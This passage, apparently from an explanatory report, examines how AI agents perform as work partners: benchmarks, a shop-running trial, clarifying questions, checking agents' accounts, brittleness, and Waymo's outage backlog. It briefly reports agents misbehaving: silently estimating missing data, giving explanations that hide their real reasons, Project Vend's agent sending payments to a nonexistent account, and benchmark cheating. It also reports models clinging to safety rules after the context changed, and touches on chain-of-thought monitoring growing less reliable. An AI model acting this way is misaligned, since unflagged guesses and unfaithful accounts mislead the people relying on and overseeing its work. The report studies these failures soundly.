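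One project was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but it had crude prongs that a jeweller would not have accepted. Another project was to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a rough, untextured shape.

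Agents can finish a week's programming but fail five out of six freelance projects, partly because many of the projects require them to operate graphical software, which they still do poorly. On the index, success does not fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly. Agents can do in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they can't do some things that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A week-long time horizon in software therefore implies very little about whether an agent can do a two-hour job in music. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety does not calculate a time horizon for these projects.

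METR and the index also apply different standards. METR's scoring programs check stated criteria, while the evaluators for the index can reject work for any reason a client might have. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge the work and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators about older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators had passed 6.3%. To catch the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and the AI judge was weak at the same software skills as the agents it was judging.

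### Work that somebody has to use

Agents are strongest at software, so it is a good field for seeing how much the standard matters. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. It grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for what goes into it, would merge the change. A maintainer might reject code that passes every test, for instance because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to modify later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison. About half of the changes from one of the strongest public models therefore met the standard, on tasks where somebody else had already decided what needed changing.

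In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured its agents on its own staff's work. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded 79% of the time when checking on the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models after training.

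The 40-hour agent in the worked example would have about an 83% chance on a three-hour task, so 46% is far below what the curve predicts. Part of the gap could come from how people estimate the time. A task that takes three hours for an employee who knows the code might take ten for an outsider of the kind METR hires. But the curve still gives a 70% chance at ten hours, so familiarity would have to save people much more time than that to explain the whole gap.

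Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees the gap as a reason to distrust forecasts based on time horizons. Naam calculated that the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are shaky, because Naam got the first set of horizons by converting scores from a different index, and METR had not measured them. The direction of the difference is more believable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own everyday work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

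### Running a shop

All of these tests end when the agent hands over its work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the few public trials of an agent in charge of an ongoing operation. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers, and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as filling the fridge.

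No single part of running the business was difficult. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run the business.

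In a second phase later in 2025, the agent ran on newer models, had better records of stock and customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly made a profit. But the agent was willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

Those models are now well out of date, and current ones would very likely do better. The trial is more useful for showing what a job requires beyond completing set tasks. The shop's losses came mostly from decisions that nobody had set as a task, such as whether an offer was worth taking up. Much of the later improvement came from procedures and records that people had designed, not just from better models. Such support would also help a human shopkeeper, so needing it is not a weakness unique to machines.

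### What "unaided" leaves out

Researchers who call an agent's work unaided usually mean that nobody helped between the start and the finish, though people may still have done a lot before and after. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) specifies that the tasks are well defined and that the intern works under human direction. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

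| Trial | Who chose the work | What people prepared | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | METR's researchers | Self-contained instructions, tools and a scoring program | The scoring program, with people reviewing suspected cheating |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelancers' clients | A brief, input files and a computer with more than 30 professional applications | Human evaluators |
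| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs chose the business, and the agent chose the stock | Starting money, tools and physical labour | Customers, and Anthropic from the shop's accounts |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's researchers | Well-defined tasks | OpenAI's researchers |

The results are still real under this division of labour. A client who hires a human freelancer also chooses the work and judges the result, and nobody says that the client helped to do it. But choosing, specifying and judging work are often somebody's job, and a test in which people do these things cannot show whether an agent could do that job. They also take time, and checking in particular can use up much of the time the agent saves.

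It can be hard to establish who did what in a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had already told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

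On either account, the agents may have done nearly all the searching. But if Mestre is right about the guidance, people supplied some of the judgement about where to look or which result deserved attention, the kind of work at which METR found agents weakest. The number of agents and the hours they ran don't show how much people guided the search, but a record of who proposed each step could.

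## Whether talking and explaining makes an agent a good partner

Much of what people contribute to an agent's work reaches it through conversation, as they write the brief, answer questions and correct mistakes. The machines that Woods called "strong silent automation" allowed very little of this. In one flight simulation, 18 experienced pilots programmed an autopilot for a landing, with altitude limits at several points on the way down, and then had to switch to a different runway. When they entered the change, the autopilot deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four pilots never noticed the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 noticed it too late to keep the plane within the limits.

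Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, use this case to show what happens when a machine does not tell its partners what it is doing. Fluent language seems to solve this problem, since a pilot could ask an AI agent which limits were still in force and tell it in one sentence to keep them. Klein and colleagues also imagine a traveller who wants the least confusing route instead of the fastest. The route-finding websites of 2004 could not provide one, because it depends on what the traveller already knows and which landmarks they would recognise. An AI agent can ask the traveller about both.

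In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case that agents which ask for clarification, take feedback as they work and hand over control in risky situations will be more reliable than agents working alone. This is a position paper, so it is better evidence of what language makes possible than of what agents do. One way to check what agents do is to test them against Klein and colleagues' requirements for joint activity: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, common ground that the participants keep repairing, and directability.

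### Keeping to the agreement

The agreement, or Basic Compact, also commits the participants to help clear up misunderstandings. Klein and colleagues give the example of Bob, who follows Alice's car home from a party because only she knows the way. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid complicated shortcuts. If Bob isn't sure that she has agreed to lead him, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and drive off.

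An agent keeps such an agreement by stopping when it needs something and by saying which parts of the job it has not done. The best evidence on stopping is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for passwords or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

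This is far more than the autopilot did. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying. A count of questions leaves out the times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

Other tests suggest that there are many such occasions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which agents tended to make up a missing detail that they needed for a tool. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, when they watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. An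 estimate would have been reasonable if the agent had made it prominent enough for the user to see.

### Predicting what an agent will do

People predict each other partly by imagining what they would do in the other's place, but Klein and colleagues point out that this usually fails with machines. A plan in plain language partly makes up for this, since the user can read it before the agent starts, but the agent will also make choices that the plan does not mention. For example, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington State and that visitors to the aquarium did not, which nobody would guess from talking to it. The likely reason is that the museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick.

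Talk is also a poor way to convey some of what a partner needs to know. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew fourteen design rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after practitioners tried them. For simple situations, they recommend numbers, icons and alerts triggered by set conditions. For complex and uncertain ones, they prefer graphs and other continuous displays that are always visible. An agent's chat messages are more like the alerts, because they contain what the agent chose to report. With a steadily updated altitude line, a pilot can see that something is wrong before anyone says so.

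### Common ground and clarifying questions

Klein and colleagues divide common ground into the knowledge and conventions that people bring to the work, what has happened since they began, and the current state of the work. A language model has broad general knowledge but little information about a particular company unless someone supplies it. Partners also have to establish that each has understood what the other said, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call grounding.

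Klein and colleagues describe a typical way for this to fail. One person assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't, and doesn't realize they need to, so they don't ask. The first person then takes this silence as a sign that the other knows. In their example, a speaker arranged for a colleague to repeat a talk in Vienna and asked an assistant to send the colleague "the presentation". She sent only the slides, not knowing that she was also meant to send a text file of handouts for an exercise. The colleague thought he had to write the missing material himself, and the speaker found out only by chance, the day before the trip.

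A clarifying question would have prevented this, and language models can ask one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether they do, using ambiguous questions, unambiguous questions, and ambiguous questions reworded to remove the ambiguity. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the models often recognised that it was. When simply asked the question, they overwhelmingly answered it instead of seeking clarification. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

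Models often fail to ask about ambiguities they can detect, which deprives people of a useful cue. The absence of a question is some evidence of understanding when it comes from a colleague who usually asks when unsure, but hardly any when it comes from a model that answers whether or not it is unsure.

Telling models to ask does not solve the problem, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, models that received such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. Li and colleagues propose a training method with a separate reward for each skill. To score a question, they measure how much the user's reply increases the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer:

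gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A question has a large gain if it brings out the missing fact and zero gain if the reply changes nothing. The other reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. Both rewards need training examples where the right answer and whether the request was ambiguous are already known. Such examples are easier to produce for factual questions than for a manager's half-formed wishes.

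Claude Code's frequent questions do not contradict these results. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and a programmer waiting at a terminal is easy to ask. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much an agent's performance improves per question, which is better than counting questions. It removes some of the information from a long, well-specified task and gives the agent a tool for asking a user who has the original instructions.

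There is less evidence on whether agents keep track of shared assumptions over a long exchange. *AgentAbstain* cites a test of ten models whose tendency to ask too little got worse as the conversation went on. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees, who disagreed about whether AI had a shared understanding of their work. One praised a tool that seemed to know what the employee was doing. Another thought AI missed what people leave unsaid, and a third complained that as a project grew, the tool did not remember "the original patterns". These are impressions of different tools, but the last complaint fits earlier research. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from that research that an agent may give a plausible account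 of what someone intends without keeping the account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives.

### An agent told to clean up a database

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer database". The manager might want it to correct errors and merge duplicate entries, or to delete customers who no longer buy anything. A good agent would first look for clues, such as a note that the company's new mailing service charges for every contact, which would make it more likely that the manager wants deletion.

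Suppose the agent is now 90% sure that the manager wants it to delete the records of the 4,000 customers who have not ordered since 2023. If it deletes them by mistake, somebody may need 40 hours to restore them and repair whatever depended on them. With a 10% chance of error, acting without asking leads to an expected 4 hours of repair work. Answering a question takes the manager perhaps five minutes, so the agent should ask.

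If the agent were equally sure that the manager wanted it to correct the spelling of street names, however, it should start work without asking. With a log of every change, a mistake might take half an hour to undo, so the expected loss would be only three minutes. The agent's confidence is the same in both cases, but this mistake is easier to reverse. Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar problem for a personal assistant, which is not much use if it asks about everything. It can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but it should not cancel an important meeting.

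An agent cannot rely on errors to know when to ask for clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on a vague request can cause irreversible mistakes, but the system it illustrates asks its follow-up question after a tool call has failed for lack of information. Waiting for a failure would not prevent a mistaken but valid command, such as one to delete 4,000 customers, because the database would carry it out without an error.

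The wording of the question matters too. "What do you mean by clean up?" leaves the manager to work out the options. "Should I only fix errors and duplicates, or also delete the 4,000 customers who haven't ordered since 2023?" takes one word to answer and shows the manager what the agent was about to do. It may also remind the manager that some of those customers still have products under warranty.

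### Redirecting an agent at work

Language has most clearly improved on earlier automation in directability. An autopilot has only the controls its designers thought of, but a manager can tell an agent to "keep anyone with a warranty" even if no designer anticipated that instruction.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users were also more willing to let it act without approving each step, doing so in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Users also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had changed the requirements (5%). Anthropic takes the figures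 to mean that experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something needs redirecting. That is plausible, though experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So as agents improve, people may need to redirect them less often. When people do redirect an agent, there may be more to undo, because the longest turns are getting longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

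An interruption alone doesn't show how well the agent followed the new direction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that Magentic-UI struggled to backtrack and adapt to users' requests. Its users often changed their goals after seeing part of the result, for example by ordering more food once they had seen the menu. Several wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and have the agent continue from there. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and current agents probably do this better. But if the manager mentions warranties when the agent is halfway through its deletions, the agent has to do more than understand the new instruction. It also has to identify which customers it has already removed, restore the right ones, and redo any later work that relied on the shorter list.

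Some forms of control do not depend on the agent's understanding. Klein and colleagues discuss policies, which are limits enforced by separate software so that a faulty agent cannot exempt itself. Claude Code now works somewhat like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced the user's approval of each action on most plans, so the February figures on approval are out of date. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way. The check could stop a dangerous deletion, but it cannot determine which of two safe actions the manager meant.

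### Explanations that are clear and explanations that are true

An agent can also explain what it has done. An explanation is understandable if the person can follow it and faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the action, and these qualities are easy to confuse.

An agent can give a clear but false explanation of what it did. Suppose it reports that it deleted 4,000 customer records because those customers had not ordered since 2023, when it actually selected every record with a blank in the "last order" column. Some of those records belong to active customers whose histories the company never copied from an older system. The manager could not discover this by reading the explanation more carefully, but could test it by filling in the blank for one inactive customer with an old date and running the selection again. If the agent now keeps that customer, the blank was the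 real reason.

Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify what the recommendation was based on. They cite research showing that even the reasoning a model writes out before answering can omit factors that influenced the answer. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, has still been valuable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. The UK AI Security Institute has since found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing.

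### Whether people can check an agent's account

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find an agent's mistakes from the record it leaves. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI with its normal display, which lists every step alongside screenshots and summaries. They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at answering an aquarium question. Many found the record long and repetitive.

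The second study compared three shorter accounts of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

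For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared the new display with the old one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and two of the four were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to judge, when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, when participants accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

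The new display made people faster at finding errors but hardly more accurate. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and they were more confident about those answers with the new one. The study had only 12 participants, so the estimates are very uncertain, and the new display could substantially improve accuracy or moderately reduce it. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

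The checklist's design helps explain the result. The checklist made the agent's account easier to understand but no more accurate, because the researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own record. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. Three disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Others wanted to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. Such a list does not have to reveal how the agent reasons. If the database agent writes "inactive means no order since 2023" before it deletes anything, the manager can correct the definition and later check whether the deleted records fit it.

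## What agents do at the edge of their competence

An agent can list the assumptions it knows it is making, but not those that neither it nor its manager has thought of. For example, neither may have considered that a supplier could change its file format overnight, or that a customer could have two accounts for a good reason. According to the argument from limits, every machine will eventually meet a situation it cannot handle. The damage then depends on what the machine does and whether anyone can help.

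### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, who complained of "strong silent automation", defines brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past what it can handle. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch and keep working when a surprise arrives.

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that the world keeps changing. Finite resources limit the range of events that any unit can handle, whether it is a person, a machine or a whole organisation. A hospital's emergency department, for instance, has only so many beds, nurses and doctors. Because the world keeps changing, some events will fall outside that range. Woods calls these events model surprises, meaning that the unit's model of the world didn't include them. An emergency department can estimate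 how often a large road accident will happen and plan for it, but it can't do this for a poison that nobody has seen before.

As demands pile up, a unit uses up its spare capacity. A department with one free bed may seem to be doing as well as one with ten, since both are treating everyone who arrives, but it is much closer to failing. A unit reaches saturation when it can no longer keep up with what is happening.

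A saturated unit has no spare capacity, so it needs neighbouring units to lend it some. Other wards can take patients, surgeons can postpone routine operations, and a second hospital can accept some of the ambulances. Neighbours can also make matters worse, for example if the wards keep their free beds for themselves and leave patients waiting in the emergency department.

People use "resilience" to mean graceful extensibility, but also two other abilities that Woods keeps separate. Robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions. A backup generator makes a hospital robust to power cuts, but it doesn't help with an event that nobody prepared for. Rebound is the ability to recover afterwards, as when a hospital reopens the day after a flood, whereas graceful extensibility matters while the surprise is still going on.

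The claim that every unit has limits, like the weak thesis about interdependence, is too general to help a designer. The rest of the theory is more useful but hard to test, because spare capacity has no standard unit and the evidence comes mostly from case studies. Woods reports that systems tend to be more brittle than the people in charge believe, because staff see bottlenecks coming and quietly fill the gaps. Managers who don't notice this may cut the spare time that makes it possible. A company that replaces those staff with an agent could make the same mistake, since it probably never included filling gaps in the agent's tasks.

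### Doyle's catch

A successful demonstration is weak evidence of how a machine will behave at its limits. In 2016 Woods named this problem Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and rapid prototyping now let engineers demonstrate almost anything if conditions are ideal enough. To be dependable in use, the machine must also handle whatever the demonstration left out.

The fault that stalled NASA's Remote Agent in space had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. A standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence, based on that record, that such a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 runs. But the rule applies only if real conditions resemble the test conditions. Benchmarks for AI agents have the same weakness. Their designers choose tasks based on their own understanding of the work, so the tasks miss model surprises, which are events that this understanding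 leaves out.

### Whether general agents are still brittle

A system is brittle if its performance falls steeply once it passes its limits. The household thermostat that Bradshaw and colleagues imagined in Antarctica is an obvious example. An AI agent can still be brittle even though it can attempt almost anything that someone can describe to it. The drop in an agent's performance can also be hard to see, because its writing stays fluent. When Magentic-UI could not find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it, half of the affected users did not notice.

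*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond when a tool stops working. The researchers wrote 830 questions about the contents of databases and gave each agent a library of 4,450 functions, small programs for looking things up. The agent had to search the library, choose functions and run them. Every question had at least two separate solutions, so the researchers could disable the function an agent tried first and still leave it a way to answer. The agent then received a plain message that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one.

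All five main models did much worse when this happened. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71% of questions right to 41%, and GPT-4o from about 61% to 38%. Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no better at withstanding the failures.

The agents' main difficulty was finding a replacement. In more than half of the failed attempts, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen 2.5, only the three functions relevant to each question, disabling one of them made little difference. These agents could often use an alternative they had been given, but they were poor at searching for one.

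This is an early result, and current agents would probably do much better. Agents that complete software tasks as long as a working week presumably get past many broken tools and failed commands. The test was also easier than most real surprises, because the agent knew at once that something had gone wrong and the researchers had made sure there was a solution.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

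An agent's own mistake may be harder to notice than a broken tool. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result has little ability to notice the error and go back, so the error spoils the work that follows. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents rarely detect a wrong early step, and that they loop instead of returning to it. The two reviews use almost the same term for this, so they may be relying on the same study.

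The ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each. If it never notices its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of finishing without one. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistakes rises to 90%. An agent that couldn't recover would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to do as well.

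The calculation assumes the risk is the same at every step. Albayaydh and colleagues think success falls faster than this on long tasks. In one test they cite, agents completed 40–50% of short web tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks when the tasks came within a long history of other activity. The agents still had the information they needed, but they lost track of the goal and repeated actions that were not working. Other studies found coding agents rereading files they had already dealt with and retrying commands that had failed.

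Much of this evidence comes from older models, and agents' recovery from errors has since improved. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better error recovery, and less to better reasoning or tool use. If that is right, agents have made substantial progress on the weakness the reviews describe. The reviewers found the most convincing progress on short, narrow and well-specified tasks. On WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, the best reported score rose from about 14% to 62% in roughly 18 months, compared with about 78% for people.

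Developers can also write recovery procedures for an agent to load when needed. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a web-search procedure that switches to an archived copy of a page if the live page loads too slowly. Such procedures are useful, but they only make the agent more robust in Woods's sense, meaning better prepared for failures that somebody has already thought of.

### Stopping, asking and working around

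An agent that recognises a limit can stop, ask for help, or look for another way to do the job. The best choice depends on the obstacle.

Stopping makes sense if the task is impossible. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would stop by giving them only functions that could not answer the question. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until it had used all its turns. Stopping does little harm when the task is a database query, but it can do a great deal when the machine is a car in the middle of a junction.

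More encouragingly, Claude Code asks questions more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it can detect, to some degree, when a task is beyond its ability. But a question helps only if someone is available to answer it and knows enough to do so.

Working around an obstacle can be resourceful or dangerous. Suppose an agent preparing a company's payroll cannot open the file of hours worked. If the server is down, the agent could sensibly use last night's backup and say so. But if the agent is denied access because the file also contains medical notes, reading the backup would breach confidentiality. The agent may not be able to tell from the error message why it cannot open the file.

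In the main test of *Hell or High Water*, every obstacle was like the broken server and another route always existed, so it made sense to keep looking. Real obstacles are more mixed, so an agent also has to recognise which ones it should leave alone. A test of recovery with none of these could reward agents for trying to get around every obstacle.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and follow a rule when the reason for it no longer applies. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions about safety, then added a sentence or two that made the previously safe answer harmful. For example, an AI system should normally be reluctant to interfere with a process on a file server, but if the process turns out to be malware encrypting everyone's files, waiting is harmful.

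| Model | Kept its original answer on safety questions | Kept its original answer on commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32% | 15% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model had answered correctly before the update. Since the models adapted better on everyday matters, Choi and Kwon conclude that the problem is specific to safety rules. They also examined 121 written answers in which models had failed to adapt, and found that nearly all the models consistently mentioned the new information but still followed the rule.

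Some of this rigidity may be worth having. A model that dropped a safety rule whenever someone told it the situation had changed would be easy to trick, and some of the models did reject the update as a possible manipulation. The models were also answering quiz questions, whereas an agent acting in a system could check the situation for itself. Still, the result means a developer cannot prevent harmful workarounds just by training an agent to hold to its rules more firmly. Separate safety software can have the same problem. In 24 further scenarios, standard filters that examined only the proposed action caught none of the harmful choices, while a checker that also had information about the situation caught all of them.

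When an agent cannot tell whether a rule still applies, the natural response is to ask a person. This works well for one agent with an attentive manager, but it can fail when many agents rely on the same few people for answers.

### When many machines ask at once

A company with 1,000 driverless cars might have 12 people who help them remotely. If each car needs help once every two hours on average, and each case takes a minute to resolve, the cars need 500 minutes of help an hour. The helpers can supply 720, so they are busy about 69% of the time.

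If the cars ran into difficulty independently, the helpers would hardly ever fall behind, because chance variation would usually keep requests within about 45 of the average of 500 an hour. The danger comes from an event that affects all the cars together. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each car now requests help three times an hour. The cars then need 3,000 minutes of help an hour, so the backlog grows by 2,280 minutes every hour, and another 38 cars get stuck every minute.

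The backlog cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for help makes no new requests. About 480 cars are stuck within the first 20 minutes, and the number levels off at 760. The 240 cars still moving then make three requests an hour each, which adds up to the 720 an hour that the helpers can answer. Each stuck car stands in the street for about an hour, waiting for a one-minute answer.

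The company would need more than 50 helpers to keep up with three requests an hour. Twelve helpers are already saturated at 0.72 requests an hour, only 44% above the normal rate.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also produced a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of some cars stopped at junctions and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their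 depots in waves.

Waymo did not say how many cars, helpers or requests were involved, so the numbers in the example are only illustrative. But its explanation fits the theory closely. The cars could mostly handle a dark junction, but together they made more requests than their shared helpers could keep up with.

Woods names three ways in which systems lose their ability to stretch, and the outage shows signs of each. First, responses fall behind events, as the confirmation checks did. Second, units work at cross-purposes. Waiting for an answer was the cautious choice for each car, but together the waiting cars blocked the streets. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require somebody to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case.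 Third, people keep using an outdated approach. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes them more robust to power cuts, but it may not help with another event that makes the whole fleet hesitate at once. Waymo also planned to improve its emergency procedures and work more closely with the city, and it had already trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. These measures are closer to graceful extensibility, because they enable the city and first responders to help Waymo in a crisis nobody has foreseen.

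### Whether capability removes the edge

A more capable machine has wider limits, and if it also recovers better from mistakes, its performance may fall less steeply beyond them. But no amount of capability removes the limits entirely, and an organisation can use up these gains by cutting its spare capacity.

Suppose the 1,000 cars improve until each needs help only 0.05 times an hour. Together they now need 50 minutes of help an hour, so the company keeps two helpers, who are still idle more than half the time. Then something unexpected raises the rate to 0.3 requests per car an hour, which is still below the old cars' normal rate. The original 12 helpers could easily have supplied the 300 minutes of help this requires, but two can supply only 120. After an hour about 155 cars are stuck, and the number is still rising.

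The company does not have to dismiss ten helpers, but the law of stretched systems predicts that organisations will use an improvement to do more with less. The two who remain may also be less ready for an emergency, since they get less practice and most of the requests they see are unusual.

The company may still have been right to improve its cars, since a service that breaks down once in several years may do less harm overall than one whose cars need rescuing every day. But even a good record on ordinary days is little help in predicting how bad the rare failures will be. To judge that, the company has to compare its spare capacity with what the whole fleet might need at once.

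An organisation can also rehearse for surprises. Woods describes organisations running critical digital services that welcome small failures, even at important times, as a chance to find out who can spot a problem, stop it from spreading and coordinate a response. Soon afterwards they review what happened without blaming anyone. They expect the next failure to look quite different, so they use these failures to practise the skills that any surprise would require.

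## How automation moves work into specifying and checking

Even when nothing surprising happens, somebody has to tell an agent what to do, and somebody usually has to check whether its output is right and fit for use. This checking, called verification work, takes time, so an agent that can do an eight-hour task may save a person much less than eight hours.

### The substitution myth

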